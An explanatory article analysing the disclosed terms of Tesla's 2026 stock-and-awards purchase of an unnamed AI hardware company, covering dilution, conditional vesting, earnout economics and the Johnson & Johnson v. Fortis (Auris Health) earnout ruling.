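# The deal structure of Tesla's 2026 purchase of an AI hardware company

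## What Tesla disclosed in April 2026

In April 2026 Tesla agreed to buy an AI hardware company for up to $2.00 billion in its own shares and equity awards, which are rights to company shares that people receive for work. The news site Electrek reported from Tesla's July filing that the purchase closed in the second quarter at $1.95 billion, with $1.73 billion of that still dependent on conditions (*Tesla quietly closes its secret ~$2 billion AI hardware deal*, 2026). Tesla has not named the company.

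Almost everything the public learned about the deal in April comes from one 50-word sentence in a quarterly report. A buyer spending this much would usually issue a press release naming the target and explaining the purchase. Tesla issued none, so the exact wording of that sentence matters more than usual, including an "and/or" and a lower-case letter.

### The quarterly report and its last note

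American companies with listed shares file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. They file a Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of their financial year and a longer annual report, the 10-K, after the fourth. A 10-Q contains the quarter's financial statements, explanatory notes, and management's commentary on the business. Outside accountants review the statements but do not audit them, and Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter labels each one "unaudited".

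A 10-Q for the first quarter of 2026 covers the period up to 31 March but comes out weeks later. Companies use the note headed "Subsequent Events" to tell investors what happened in between. Under US accounting rules, the treatment of an event depends on whether it reveals something about conditions that already existed at the end of the quarter. If a court ruling in April settles how much a company owes in a lawsuit that was already running in March, the company corrects its March figures. A contract signed in April did not exist in March, so the company leaves the figures unchanged. If omitting the contract would mislead readers, the company describes it in a note and estimates its financial effect.

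Tesla entered the agreement after the first quarter ended, so none of the $2.00 billion appears in its balance sheet for 31 March. The first-quarter cash flow statement does list a separate $2.00 billion payment, which Tesla made in March for a stake of less than 1% in SpaceX, the rocket company that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also runs. The two deals fall in different quarters, although the first press report on the hardware deal, Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) quietly discloses $2 billion AI hardware company acquisition* (2026), counted them together as some $4 billion of AI deals "in a single quarter".

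The sentence about the hardware company makes up all of Note 14, the last note in the financial statements, on page 27 of a 40-page report. Electrek described it as buried there. Its position is weak evidence that Tesla wanted to hide the deal, since companies customarily put subsequent events at or near the end of their notes. Electrek also pointed out that the shareholder letter and the earnings call didn't mention the deal, which custom explains less easily.

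Accounts date the disclosure to either 22 or 23 April, and both dates have a basis. Tesla published its results at about 3 p.m. Central time on 22 April, as its head of investor relations says in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The SEC's electronic system accepted the 10-Q that evening, but a filing that arrives after 5:30 p.m. Eastern time normally takes the date of the next business day. Equibles, a financial data site, therefore lists an 8-K (the form for news between the regular reports) on 22 April and the 10-Q on 23 April. Electrek's article came out the morning after the call.

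### The sentence, phrase by phrase

Tesla wrote that it had "entered into an agreement to acquire" the company. This means a contract was signed, which is firmer than talks or a letter of intent, and the signing took place between 1 and 22 April. The company still belonged to its old owners until the deal closed. Tesla did not publish an expected closing date or the terms on which either side could withdraw. In its note on the SpaceX stake, Tesla mentioned that it had first received regulatory approvals. Note 14 does not mention approvals, and it is not clear whether this deal needed none or Tesla left them out of a very short note.

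Tesla described the target only as an "AI hardware company", a term with no fixed definition. It presumably excludes pure software firms, but it could cover designers of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic that neural networks run on), makers of the links that join chips together, firms that package several chips into one unit, and perhaps makers of servers or cooling equipment. Electrek drew up a similar list in April and added any company with patents or know-how useful to Tesla's chip factory plans. Gizmodo's *Tesla Reveals Mysterious $2 Billion AI Hardware Deal in SEC Filing* (2026) leaned towards a chip company, because the deal fell in the same month as two pieces of news about Tesla's chip projects. That guess is reasonable, but it rests on timing. Tesla did not disclose the company's headcount, revenue or location, or whether it had ever sold a product.

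With "up to $2.00 billion" Tesla set a ceiling. This is the headline price, the most Tesla could pay if every condition comes true, and it is not an estimate of what Tesla expected to pay or of what the company was worth on the day of signing. Tesla gave no floor. It did put a figure on the part of the price that depends on conditions, "approximately $1.8 billion", and from there a reader can work out the rest:

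- conditional portion: $1.8 billion ÷ $2.00 billion = about 90% of the headline price
- unconditional portion: $2.00 billion − $1.8 billion = about $200 million, or 10%

The $200 million figure is imprecise because Tesla gave the ceiling to two decimal places but the conditional portion to only one, with "approximately" in front. If the conditional portion was between $1.75 billion and $1.85 billion, the unconditional portion, the only money not tied to later events, could have been anywhere from $150 million to $250 million. It came to $222 million at closing. The conditional share varies only from 87.5% to 92.5% over the same range, so "about nine-tenths conditional" is a safe description of the April terms.

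Electrek called the $200 million "guaranteed", which slightly overstated its status in April. Tesla disclosed only the amount subject to service conditions or milestones. The $200 million is what remains after subtracting that amount from the total, and in April it still depended on the purchase closing.

The payment is in "Tesla common stock and equity awards", with no cash. Common stock means ordinary Tesla shares, which trade on Nasdaq. In a typical purchase, the target's owners receive shares for the company, and its staff receive equity awards for future work. Tesla did not disclose how the $2.00 billion is divided between the two. The figures would fit a split of about $200 million in common stock for the owners and about $1.8 billion in awards for the staff, but Note 14 does not confirm it. Some of the conditional portion may be common stock, because a buyer can also attach conditions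 to ordinary shares, for instance by making founders give theirs back if they leave early. Tesla also did not disclose the number of shares or the share price it used to calculate the $2.00 billion.

Tesla described the conditions as "certain service conditions and/or performance milestones". A service condition requires a person to keep working for the company for a stated time, and a performance milestone requires a result. The "and/or" allows for very different arrangements. An engineer might earn one block of shares by staying for some years and a separate block when the technology works. Or every share might require both, so someone could stay the full term and receive nothing because the technology failed. Lawyers use "certain" for conditions that appear in the contract but not in the filing.

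The sentence ends with the words "dependent on the successful deployment of the company's technology", which could apply to the milestones alone or to the service conditions too. The narrower reading is more natural, since a service condition depends on time and not on whether a chip works. If that reading is right, Tesla did not disclose how much of the $1.8 billion depends on deployment. It could be nearly all or a modest part, with the rest earned through continued employment.

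The test concerns the target's technology, so success with one of Tesla's own chips would not by itself meet it. Tesla defines itself as "the Company" in Note 1 of the same report and begins Note 14 with that capitalised form, but it attributes the technology to a lower-case "company", which must be the target.

"Deployment" suggests actual use, so a finished design or a working prototype would probably not count. The April wording does not specify where the technology has to run (cars, robots, data centres, a chip factory), in what quantity, by what date, or who decides whether a deployment was successful. Electrek inferred that nobody had yet put the technology to use at scale. That is probably right, since Tesla would have little reason to offer so much for something already done. But the wording would also fit technology that works well elsewhere and that Tesla had yet to build into its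 own products, so it does not prove that the technology was immature.

### Tesla's chip work in spring 2026

Tesla had several projects that could use an AI hardware company. In April it finished the design of AI5, an inference processor, which runs a trained neural network in a product such as a car or a robot, according to Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026). Electrek dated the tape-out, when a finished design is ready to go to the manufacturer, to 15 April. Another chip, AI6, was to follow. Tesla was also developing Dojo 3, custom silicon for training neural networks, which it hoped would cut training costs over time. Tesla and SpaceX planned Terafab, a factory that would make logic and memory chips and package them on one site. Tesla said it would be the largest chip plant ever, and the first step was a research plant on Tesla's Texas campus. The chipmaker Intel joined the venture in April,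 Gizmodo reported. Tesla expected capital spending above $25 billion in 2026, up from about $8.5 billion in 2025, though part of that was for factories, data centres and vehicles for its own fleet. The target could plausibly fit any of these projects except AI5, because Tesla finished that design in the same month it signed the agreement, too late to add new technology to the chip unless the two companies were already working together.

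### Timeline

- 1–22 April 2026: Tesla signs the agreement. It has not published the exact day.
- 22 April 2026: the SEC accepts the first-quarter 10-Q in the evening, with 23 April as the official filing date. Note 14 is the first disclosure of the deal.
- By 30 June 2026: the purchase closes. Tesla placed the closing in the second quarter, again without a day.
- 22–23 July 2026: Tesla (2026) releases its second-quarter results on 22 July. The July 10-Q, with the closing figures, was public by the next morning: a Chinese news flash, Sina Finance's *特斯拉公司：第二季度通过资产收购收购了一家人工智能硬件公司* (2026), carried the $1.95 billion price at 18:09 Beijing time on 23 July, which is 6:09 a.m. in New York.
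- October 2026: Tesla publishes its third-quarter results on 21 October, the date of the report by Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*. The October 10-Q, Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter, covers the period to 30 September.

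## Paying in stock and equity awards instead of cash

Tesla paid for the hardware company only in its own shares and rights to its shares, although it had the money to pay cash. It held $44.74 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of March 2026, and it bought its SpaceX stake with cash that same month.

### Stock for owners, awards for staff

A buyer that gives a seller common stock is paying for the company. The seller exchanges shares in the target for shares in the buyer and owes no work in return. A venture capital fund can be paid this way, as can a founder who plans to leave right after closing. The sellers own the shares from closing, though US securities law often requires them to wait some months before reselling them on the open market.

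An equity award is stock-based pay that the recipient earns ("vests") over time or by reaching a goal. Large American technology companies usually grant restricted stock units, each a promise to deliver one share later if the holder meets the conditions. Someone who resigns early loses the unvested units. Stock options, the other common form, give the holder the right to buy shares at a price set on the grant date, so they are worth using only if the market price has risen above it. Tesla grants both kinds to employees and has not disclosed which it used here.

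The same headline price can therefore be worth very different amounts to the target's owners and staff. Suppose Tesla paid the owners $222 million in common stock and put the other $1.73 billion into awards for staff. An outside investor who owned 20% of the company would receive about $44 million. A founder with the same stake who joined Tesla would also get about $44 million as an owner, but could earn a good deal more as an employee. If the whole $1.95 billion had gone to the owners, a 20% stake would have brought up to $390 million. Outsiders can't tell how much the former owners received for their shares without knowing the actual split.

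With restricted stock, which falls between the two, the company issues actual shares on the day of the grant, and the holder must return them if the conditions aren't met. Tesla has paid Musk in this form. Restricted shares are added to a company's share count immediately, while restricted stock units are added only when they vest. This difference helps in estimating how much of this deal's stock Tesla has issued so far.

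### Fixed dollars or fixed shares

A contract that pays in stock can fix either the number of shares or their dollar value. Suppose an engineer's award was worth $3.76 million in late April, when Tesla traded at about $376, and the share price then halved. If the contract fixed the number of shares, the engineer would still receive 10,000, now worth $1.88 million. If it fixed the dollar value, Tesla would have to deliver 20,000 shares, and its existing shareholders would bear the loss through greater dilution. If the price rose instead, the engineer would gain under a fixed number of shares, and existing shareholders would gain under a fixed dollar value.

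Tesla's shares fell 13% on 23 July, the day after its second-quarter results, according to S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences* (2026). If Tesla had fixed the number of shares, the $1.73 billion conditional portion still outstanding lost about $225 million in potential value that day, slightly more than the entire unconditional portion. If Tesla had fixed the dollar value, it would have needed about 15% more shares to deliver the same value at the new price.

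Many deals set a dollar amount and convert it into a fixed number of shares, using an average price from around the signing or closing date. Employers commonly do the same with staff equity awards, converting on the grant date. Tesla has not disclosed which method applies here, but this one would be a sensible guess, and it would leave the recipients bearing any price changes after closing.

The fall from $2.00 billion in April to $1.95 billion at closing doesn't show whether the deal fixed a dollar value or a number of shares. "Up to" suggests a dollar ceiling, but a fixed number of shares would also produce these figures if the share price at closing was 2.5% below the one Tesla used in April. At that April price, the $222 million would have been about $228 million and the $1.73 billion about $1.77 billion, which Tesla could fairly have described as "approximately $1.8 billion". A renegotiated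 price or a few employees turning down their awards would explain the fall just as well.

### How many shares the deal involves

Dividing the headline price by Tesla's share price gives the number of shares. Tesla's shares were at about $376 on 27 April, according to Electrek's *Tesla files to deliver Elon Musk’s $56 billion pay package* (2026). The share price at closing is harder to determine without an exact date, but in mid-June, shortly before the quarter ended, Electrek reported a price of $404.66 from one of Musk's filings. Shepparton News (2026) reported a price of about $364, which is useful as a low-side check, although it dates from after-hours trading on 22 July, at least three weeks after the deal closed.

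| Share price | Headline price in shares | Conditional portion | Unconditional portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $376 (27 April, April terms) | 5.3 million | 4.8 million | 0.5 million |
| $404.66 (mid-June, closing terms) | 4.8 million | 4.3 million | 0.5 million |
| $364 (22 July, closing terms) | 5.4 million | 4.8 million | 0.6 million |

On 16 April Tesla had 3,755,723,871 shares outstanding, so the largest of these figures is 0.14% of the company. If every condition were met, an investor's 1% stake would fall to 0.9986%. Tesla issued about 4 million shares under its ordinary staff awards in the first quarter, so the most it could issue for this deal equals roughly four months of those awards.

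The 3.756 billion figure includes about 520 million restricted shares that Musk had not earned. Leaving them out raises the deal's share to only about 0.17%.

### Reasons for not paying cash

Tesla has not explained why it chose stock and equity awards over cash. An obvious possible reason is to save cash for capital spending. Tesla warned in April that spending on the scale of its $25 billion plan would require money beyond its operating cash flow. Capital spending reached a record $5.79 billion in the second quarter, according to S&P Global. *Earnings at Musk's Tesla fall as spending on research cuts into profit* (Veiga, 2026) reports that chief financial officer Vaibhav Taneja told analysts in July that capital spending would keep growing for another two to three years.

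The amounts give this reason little support. If operating cash flow had stayed at its first-quarter level, the $25 billion plan would have reduced Tesla's cash balance by about $10.7 billion between March and December, to roughly $34 billion. Paying the full headline price in cash would have reduced it further, to $32 billion. Tesla could also have attached the same conditions to a cash payment, so that only the unconditional portion was due at closing. At its second-quarter pace, Tesla spent $222 million on capital projects every three and a half days.

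The year turned out to be easier on Tesla's finances than planned. In October Tesla cut its 2026 capital spending forecast to more than $20 billion, after spending $13.01 billion in nine months, and third-quarter free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) was $1.53 billion, according to *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* (Lambert, 2026). At the end of September Tesla held $45.4 billion, about $0.7 billion more than in March. That balance slightly overstates Tesla's financial position, because its unpaid bills for equipment and construction rose from $2.81 billion to $3.67 billion over the same six months. Tesla's managers could not have known any of this in April and may simply have been cautious, although they had not been cautious in March, when they paid cash for the SpaceX stake.

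Buyers also pay in stock to give a team a stake in the company's success. The conditions attached to the payment probably motivate the team more than the stock itself does. Tesla could have promised cash to people who stayed and got the technology running, and they would have had much the same reason to stay. Shares also expose them to Tesla's share price, but the company is worth about $1.4 trillion, so one hardware team can barely move it. If the team's work added $1 billion to Tesla's value, the share price would rise by about 27 cents. Stock can even weaken the incentive to stay, since a fixed number of shares may no longer be worth waiting for after a steep fall in the price.

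Paying in stock does match the way Tesla pays its own engineers. At the end of March, other employees held performance-based awards covering 13.6 million shares, with most of the expense charged to research and development. The conditional portion of this deal would increase that number by about a third.

Tesla's high valuation is an argument for paying in stock, because paying in cash would have meant giving up more income. Tesla earned about $2.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so at the April share price the market valued it at around 400 times a year's profit. At that rate of profit, the 5.3 million shares in the April terms carry a claim on roughly $4.5 million a year. Tesla earned $434 million in interest in the first quarter, a return of about 3.9% a year on its cash and investments. At that rate, $1.95 billion in cash would earn about $76 million a year before tax.

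Paying in shares is a bargain only if the shares are overpriced. Investors pay 400 times earnings because they expect far larger profits later, from robotaxis and humanoid robots among other things. If those profits arrive, the 5.3 million shares will carry a claim on them too, and the stock will not have been a cheap way to pay. A board is unlikely to say publicly that its shares are overpriced, but a reader who commented on Electrek's July article argued that it is rational to spend overpriced shares on things that are less overpriced.

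Tax could also have mattered. US law lets sellers who take shares instead of cash postpone tax on their gains if a deal meets certain tests, but Tesla has not disclosed how this deal was taxed.

If the conditional portion consists largely of awards to staff, Tesla was paying new engineers the same way it pays its existing ones, which would explain most of the payment without any of these reasons. The SpaceX purchase fits this explanation, since it began as an investment in Musk's AI company xAI and came with no staff for Tesla to pay.

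### The 198 million new shares

In July Electrek complained that Tesla's shareholders were "diluting themselves by hundreds of millions of shares" to fund deals they could not see or evaluate, citing a rise of roughly 198 million in Tesla's share count over the first half of 2026. The share count did rise, but this deal would account for less than 3% of the increase even at its maximum. The SpaceX stake, the other deal Electrek criticised in the article, involved no new Tesla shares.

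Nearly all of the increase was Musk's pay. In 2018 Tesla granted him options that, after two stock splits, covered 303,960,630 shares at $23.34 each. A Delaware court cancelled the grant, and the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025. Tesla's *Form S-8* (2026) registered all of these shares for use as pay in April, and Musk exercised the options in mid-June. He let Tesla keep 17,531,857 of the shares instead of paying the $7.1 billion exercise cost in cash, as Electrek reported at the time, and received the remaining 286,428,773. He will lose these restricted shares if he leaves his executive role before January 2028.

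Musk's forfeiture of 96 million restricted shares on 21 April 2026 offset part of this. Tesla had given him the shares in August 2025, while the court case was unresolved, as a stand-in for the cancelled options. He gave them up because Tesla's board had ruled out paying him twice. *Schedule 13G* (Musk, 2026), a form on which large shareholders report their holdings, lists both changes, which together added 190.4 million shares, or about 96% of the rise.

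| Change in shares outstanding, first half of 2026 | Millions |
|---|---|
| Issued to Musk for the 2018 options | +286.4 |
| Forfeited by Musk (2025 interim award) | −96.0 |
| Staff awards, first quarter | about +4 |
| Everything else in the second quarter, including this deal | about +4 |
| Total | about +198 |

Investors could also anticipate the new shares from Musk's options, because companies publish a "diluted" share count that includes the shares existing options and awards could create. In the first quarter, Tesla's diluted count was already 304 million higher than its basic count, and Musk's options presumably made up most of the difference.

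Electrek's "hundreds of millions" would have fairly described Musk's pay. Tesla's share count rose by 535 million during 2025, and about 520 million of those shares came from two grants of restricted stock to Musk. He later forfeited the first grant, of 96 million shares, and he keeps the second, of 423.7 million, only if Tesla reaches a series of market-value and operating targets. Electrek's objection to the secrecy of the hardware deal does not depend on how many shares Tesla issued.

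Between 16 April and 15 October, Tesla's share count rose by 197,034,075. Musk's net gain accounts for all but 6.6 million of those shares. At the first-quarter pace, ordinary staff awards alone would have used about 8 million. That pace varies from quarter to quarter, but the 6.6 million is unlikely to also include the 4.3 to 4.8 million shares for the conditional portion of the hardware deal. Tesla therefore probably did not issue that portion as restricted stock at closing. It more likely granted units or options that may become shares later.

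The unconditional portion, around half a million shares, fits easily. Tesla's accounts also suggest that it issued some stock to sellers at closing. They described its new shares as issued for "equity incentive awards" in the first quarter and added "and acquisitions" in the second. On these figures, existing shareholders had given up about 0.015% of Tesla for the hardware company by October.

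## Service conditions and deployment milestones

Tesla has not disclosed whether the $1.73 billion conditional portion depends on people staying at Tesla, on their technology working, or on both. The answer could change the deal's expected cost by several hundred million dollars. It also determines whether an investor who never worked for Tesla can collect any of that money.

### Two kinds of condition, and earnouts

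Each employee meets or misses a service condition individually. Suppose an engineer holds 4,000 restricted stock units that vest in four equal yearly blocks. If she resigns after two and a half years, she keeps 2,000 shares and loses the rest, whether or not her project succeeded. A deployment milestone has the same result for everyone whose award depends on it, so even a gifted engineer gets nothing from that award if the chip fails because of a colleague's mistake.

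An earnout is a part of the acquisition price that the buyer pays the sellers only if agreed results are achieved after closing. A 2024 literature review, *Earnouts in mergers and acquisitions*, covers payments linked to financial or non-financial targets, so a buyer could attach the same deployment test to an earnout and to an employee's award. But an earnout goes to the sellers in proportion to the shares they sold, so a venture fund receives its full share even if nobody from the fund works for the buyer.

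Founders are usually both sellers and employees, which makes it hard to separate purchase price from pay. If a buyer makes a founder's share of the earnout depend on staying for three years, that deferred price is effectively pay for staying.

### Who gets paid under each reading

The table shows what two example parties could receive from the conditional portion. One is an engineer with Tesla awards worth $10 million, and the other is a venture fund that owned 20% of the target but does no work for Tesla.

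| Outcome | Service only | Milestone only | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer stays, technology deployed | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Engineer stays, technology not deployed | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| Engineer leaves early, technology deployed | $0 | $10 million | $0 |
| Engineer leaves early, technology not deployed | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fund, technology deployed | $0 | A share, if the contract includes sellers | $0 |
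| Fund, technology not deployed | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The fund can collect only if the conditional portion depends on milestones alone, in which case its payment would be an earnout. If the whole conditional portion were an earnout, the fund's 20% would be worth up to $346 million. A contract could also tie the fund's payment to whether the founders stay, but investors would presumably resist terms that depend on other people's career decisions.

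Milestone-only terms suit sellers but would be odd for staff, who normally lose unvested awards when they leave. A staff award with a deployment milestone therefore usually has a service condition too. Staff awards could realistically require service only, require both service and a milestone, or be split into blocks with different conditions. Tesla's July filing referred to "performance-based awards", Electrek reported, so at least some of the awards depend on more than staying at the company.

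### The expected payment

If every conditional share requires both, the expected payment in billions of dollars is:

0.22 + 1.73 × m × s

Here m is the chance that the technology meets the milestone, and s is the chance that a holder still works at Tesla if it does. Multiplying them gives the chance that both happen. Estimates of s must assume that the technology works, since people are more likely to stay with a project that is going well. For a whole team, s is an average weighted by the size of each award, so a founder with a fifth of the awards has a fifth of the weight.

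Tesla has not published m or s. With invented values of m = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the chance of meeting both conditions is 0.4, so the conditional portion contributes $0.69 billion. The expected payment is then about $0.91 billion, less than half the headline price. If a tenth of the team left each year, s would be about 0.8 for a milestone two years away and about 0.66 for one four years away. The longer wait would reduce the expected payment to $0.79 billion.

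With these values and a single all-or-nothing milestone, Tesla would be equally likely to pay $0.22 billion or about $1.60 billion, so the actual payment is unlikely to be close to the expected value of $0.91 billion. Several smaller milestones would narrow that range, and the formula would then need a separate m and s for each.

If payment depends only on the milestone, s drops out and the expected payment is 0.22 + 1.73 × m. If it depends only on service, m drops out, but the formula then uses the overall chance that a holder stays, whether the project succeeds or fails. For example, if 80% of holders would stay after a success and 50% after a failure, and the two outcomes are equally likely, 65% would stay overall. The table applies the 80% and 50% rates at three values of m.

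| Expected payment, $ billion (illustrative) | m = 0.2 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.33 |
| Milestone only | 0.57 | 1.09 | 1.60 |
| Service only | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.50 |

The "and/or" matters most if the technology is doubtful. The gap between "service only" and "both required" is about $700 million at m = 0.2 and about $170 million at m = 0.8. Tesla found in July that the performance conditions were "improbable", so the right-hand column is a poor guess for that date, but the finding doesn't give a value for m.

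### What conditional pay solves

Buyers and sellers of unproven technology often disagree about whether it will work. Suppose a chip that works would be worth $1 billion to its owners if their company stayed independent and $2 billion to Tesla, while a chip that fails would be worth nothing to either. The owners put the chance of success at 80%, so they want at least $800 million. Tesla's engineers put it at 30%, so Tesla will pay at most $600 million. The two sides therefore can't agree on a fixed price, even though a working chip would be worth more to Tesla than to its owners.

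A payment of $1.5 billion due only on success suits both the owners and Tesla. The owners expect to receive $1.2 billion, and Tesla expects to pay $450 million for something it values at $600 million. A buyer with serious doubts can therefore offer a large headline price. Private equity funds have been using earnouts in this way to reach deals despite disagreements over price. S&P Global (2025) counted $51.32 billion of private equity and venture capital exits with an earnout component in the year to 31 October 2025, more than in any full year since at least 2018.

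The same payment helps when the sellers know more than the buyer. Owners who know of a fatal flaw and see only a 5% chance of success would value the $1.5 billion promise at $75 million and hold out for money up front. Owners with good test results would accept it gladly, so acceptance gives the buyer some evidence that the technology works. *Earnouts in Corporate Acquisitions* (2018) describes this as a way for high-quality sellers to signal what they know. Consistent with this, Datar, Frankel and Wolfson (2001), in *Earnouts*, found earnouts more likely when the target was a smaller private company in a different industry from the buyer, or had more assets missing from its accounts, such as know-how. Buyers have the most trouble judging the value of such targets.

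The owners' acceptance of Tesla's deal is weaker evidence that they expected the full payout than the $1.73 billion suggests. If they were content with $222 million, they could have treated the rest as an unlikely bonus.

Conditional pay can also keep people in their jobs, and Electrek read the April terms as partly a retention mechanism. Under a pure service condition, an engineer earning $10 million evenly over four years gives up $2.5 million for every year she leaves early. A milestone also gives her a reason to work toward a specific goal, but it makes her reward less certain.

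### Control over deployment

The milestone requires deployment, which depends on a budget, data centres and product plans that Tesla controls. In its first-quarter 10-Q, Tesla warned that the pace of its capital spending may depend on "overall priority among projects". A working chip could miss its milestone because Tesla funded another project instead.

Tesla could have a financial reason to leave a working chip unused. If 80% of the awards were still in place when the milestone was met, the payout would cost existing shareholders about $1.38 billion in new shares. If the chip would save Tesla only $1 billion compared with the next best option, Tesla would do better to use that option. It could instead offer the team a smaller payment and deploy the better chip. However, chip engineers talk to one another, and a company that shelved good work to avoid paying for it would struggle to hire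 the next team.

"Successful" deployment also needs a test. A contract might require 10,000 units to run in a Tesla data centre for 90 days before the end of 2028, or it might leave the decision to Tesla's board. A numerical target is easier to check but gives the team a reason to rush out units that Tesla would rather redesign. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *M&A Earnouts, Risk Allocation, and Post-Closing Incentive Conflicts* (2026) describes the same conflict in deals where the seller's managers keep running the business and the buyer may accuse them of meeting short-term targets in ways that harm long-term value. Leaving the decision to the board removes the reason to rush but makes the engineers rely on the board's goodwill.

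The causes of a missed milestone are hard to separate. *Earnouts in M&A* (2026), a paper from the consultancy Charles River Associates, points out that courts have to work out whether the buyer's conduct or outside events caused the miss. A chip might be late because of a budget cut at Tesla, a shortage at a packaging supplier and a design flaw, all in the same year.

The conditions can also drive away the people they are meant to keep. Suppose the engineer gets her $10 million only if she stays and deployment happens, and she comes to believe the chance of deployment has dropped from 50% to 5%. The expected value of staying until the end falls from $5 million to $500,000, which a rival could beat with a signing bonus. The award therefore gives her the least reason to stay when the project is in the most trouble, and each departure lowers m for everyone who remains. A separate block with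 only a service condition would reduce this problem because it keeps its value when the milestone seems out of reach.

### How often earnouts pay

Unlike Tesla's milestones, earnouts have a track record. The most detailed recent figures come from *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) by SRS Acquiom, which represents selling shareholders after a deal closes. The report draws on deals the company has worked on, and sellers who worry about earnouts are potential customers.

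Earnouts appeared in 24% of its 2025 deals outside the life sciences, up from 17% in 2014–2022. The share was 22% for technology targets and 6% for deals worth more than $750 million.

In one sample of 100 earnout deals that closed between 2021 and mid-2024, buyers had paid at least something in 59%, but sellers had received only 21% of the maximum dollars. The sample counts payments to date, so the 21% could still rise. Life-science deals are probably a better comparison for a deployment milestone, because drug and device deals often depend on technical or regulatory results. Even after leaving out milestones that were not yet due, SRS Acquiom found that buyers had paid just 19% of the dollars across nearly 350 life-science deals since 2008.

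If m × s were 0.21 or 0.19, Tesla's expected payment would be about $0.58 billion or $0.55 billion, respectively. These comparisons are rough because nobody outside the deal knows whether Tesla's tests are easier or harder than usual.

Tesla's conditional portion is also far larger, relative to the money paid at closing, than a normal earnout. SRS Acquiom finds that earnouts tend to make up a larger share of the price in small deals, but even among deals with upfront payments of $50 million or less, the median potential earnout in 2025 was 57% of the closing payment. Tesla's conditional portion is about 780% of its unconditional portion. Sellers would rarely agree to defer that much of their price, so much of the $1.73 billion is more likely pay for future work.

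Averages are a weak guide to any single contract. Cain, Denis and Denis (2011) found in *Earnouts* that earnouts vary widely in size, performance measure, period and form of payment. Their results support the view that buyers and sellers choose terms to limit the costs of uncertainty about the target's value. According to the working-paper version, terms also vary with the target's growth opportunities and with how closely the buyer integrates it. Integration could explain why Tesla chose a deployment milestone. If the target's technology is built into a Tesla computer or car, it has no separate revenue to measure, so deployment is one of the few results Tesla can tie payment to.

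### The Auris Health milestones

*The real effects of earnout contracts in M&As* quotes the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster's warning that an earnout can turn "today's disagreement over price into tomorrow's litigation over outcome". A recent Delaware example is the dispute over Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots.

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris in 2019 for $3.4 billion in cash plus up to $2.35 billion in earnouts, according to Justice LeGrow's Delaware Supreme Court opinion in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). Eight of the ten earnout milestones required clearances from the US Food and Drug Administration, and two required sales. Auris's leaders worried that J&J would favour Verb, a surgical robot it was already developing, so they insisted on a clause that required J&J to pursue the regulatory milestones with the effort it would give its own "priority" devices.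 The contract also barred J&J from acting with the intent to avoid an earnout.

Within days of closing, J&J set up a contest between Verb and iPlatform, Auris's main robot. More than 80 Auris staff dropped their planned work to prepare a months-old prototype for it. iPlatform won, but J&J combined the two projects anyway and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team. Every engineer on iPlatform's original clinical engineering team left within a year. J&J predicted in its own documents that combining the robots would cause a one-year delay. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones, the finance chief replied that the value improved after considering what would happen to the contingent payment. J&J shelved iPlatform by the end of 2021 and never paid any of the earnouts.

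Fortis Advisors, acting for Auris's former shareholders, sued in 2020, and the trial judge awarded them more than $1 billion in 2024. She calculated the contract damages by multiplying the payment for each missed iPlatform milestone by the chance of success that both sides had expected at the time of the merger. The damages were 75% of $400 million for the first milestone and 80% of a combined $750 million for five others, or $900 million in total. Her calculation matches the conditional term of the expected-payment formula with m but without s, because the shareholders did not have to work for J&J.

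On 12 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the part of the award against J&J for the first milestone and upheld the rest. The first milestone accounted for $300 million of the trial award, according to *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues). The contract required clearance through the FDA's 510(k) route, but after the deal closed, the FDA stopped accepting first-generation surgical robots through it. The trial judge had held that J&J's implied duty of good faith required it to pursue another route and treat that approval as equivalent. The Supreme Court disagreed because both companies could have foreseen the change and had written "510(k)" into every regulatory milestone. In *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026) interpret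 the ruling as support for holding parties to the terms they wrote.

J&J did worse on the efforts clause, which it argued preserved its commercial judgement. The clause listed ten factors J&J could consider, including profitability. The court held that the word "priority" still prevented J&J from setting the milestones aside whenever they conflicted with its other business interests, according to the headnotes to LeGrow's opinion. The court also upheld a finding of fraud over a $100 million milestone, which J&J's chief executive had described as nearly certain without disclosing a patient's death and an FDA investigation. The final judgment, entered on 26 January, was about $811 million, which Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that won the case, called the largest earnout-related award in Delaware's history.

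### From earnouts to employee awards

The wording of a milestone also matters for an employee's award. If Tesla's milestone required the technology to run in Dojo 3, and Tesla cancelled Dojo 3, an engineer could not count on a court to rule that using the technology in a robot met the milestone.

Contracts protect against a buyer neglecting a project only if someone negotiated that protection. Auris's shareholders recovered nothing for the two sales milestones, together worth $1 billion, because the efforts clause did not cover those milestones and the shareholders could not prove that J&J's attempt to avoid paying had caused the missed sales. Employees often sign the company's standard award agreement, which is unlikely to promise that the company will pursue a particular project. The target's founders may have had enough bargaining power to get such a promise from Tesla, but its junior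 engineers probably did not.

Auris's staff had less protection than its former shareholders, even though both had a stake in the same milestones. J&J had offered employees bonuses for reaching them. In 2020, two months after writing the value of the earnouts down to zero, it replaced those bonuses with a single one for a later and vaguer approval. J&J executives told staff that the original milestones had been "canceled". J&J could not cancel its contract with the former shareholders in this way, and they won in court. Stock awards are usually harder to withdraw than bonuses, since many plans require the holder's consent to a change that harms them.

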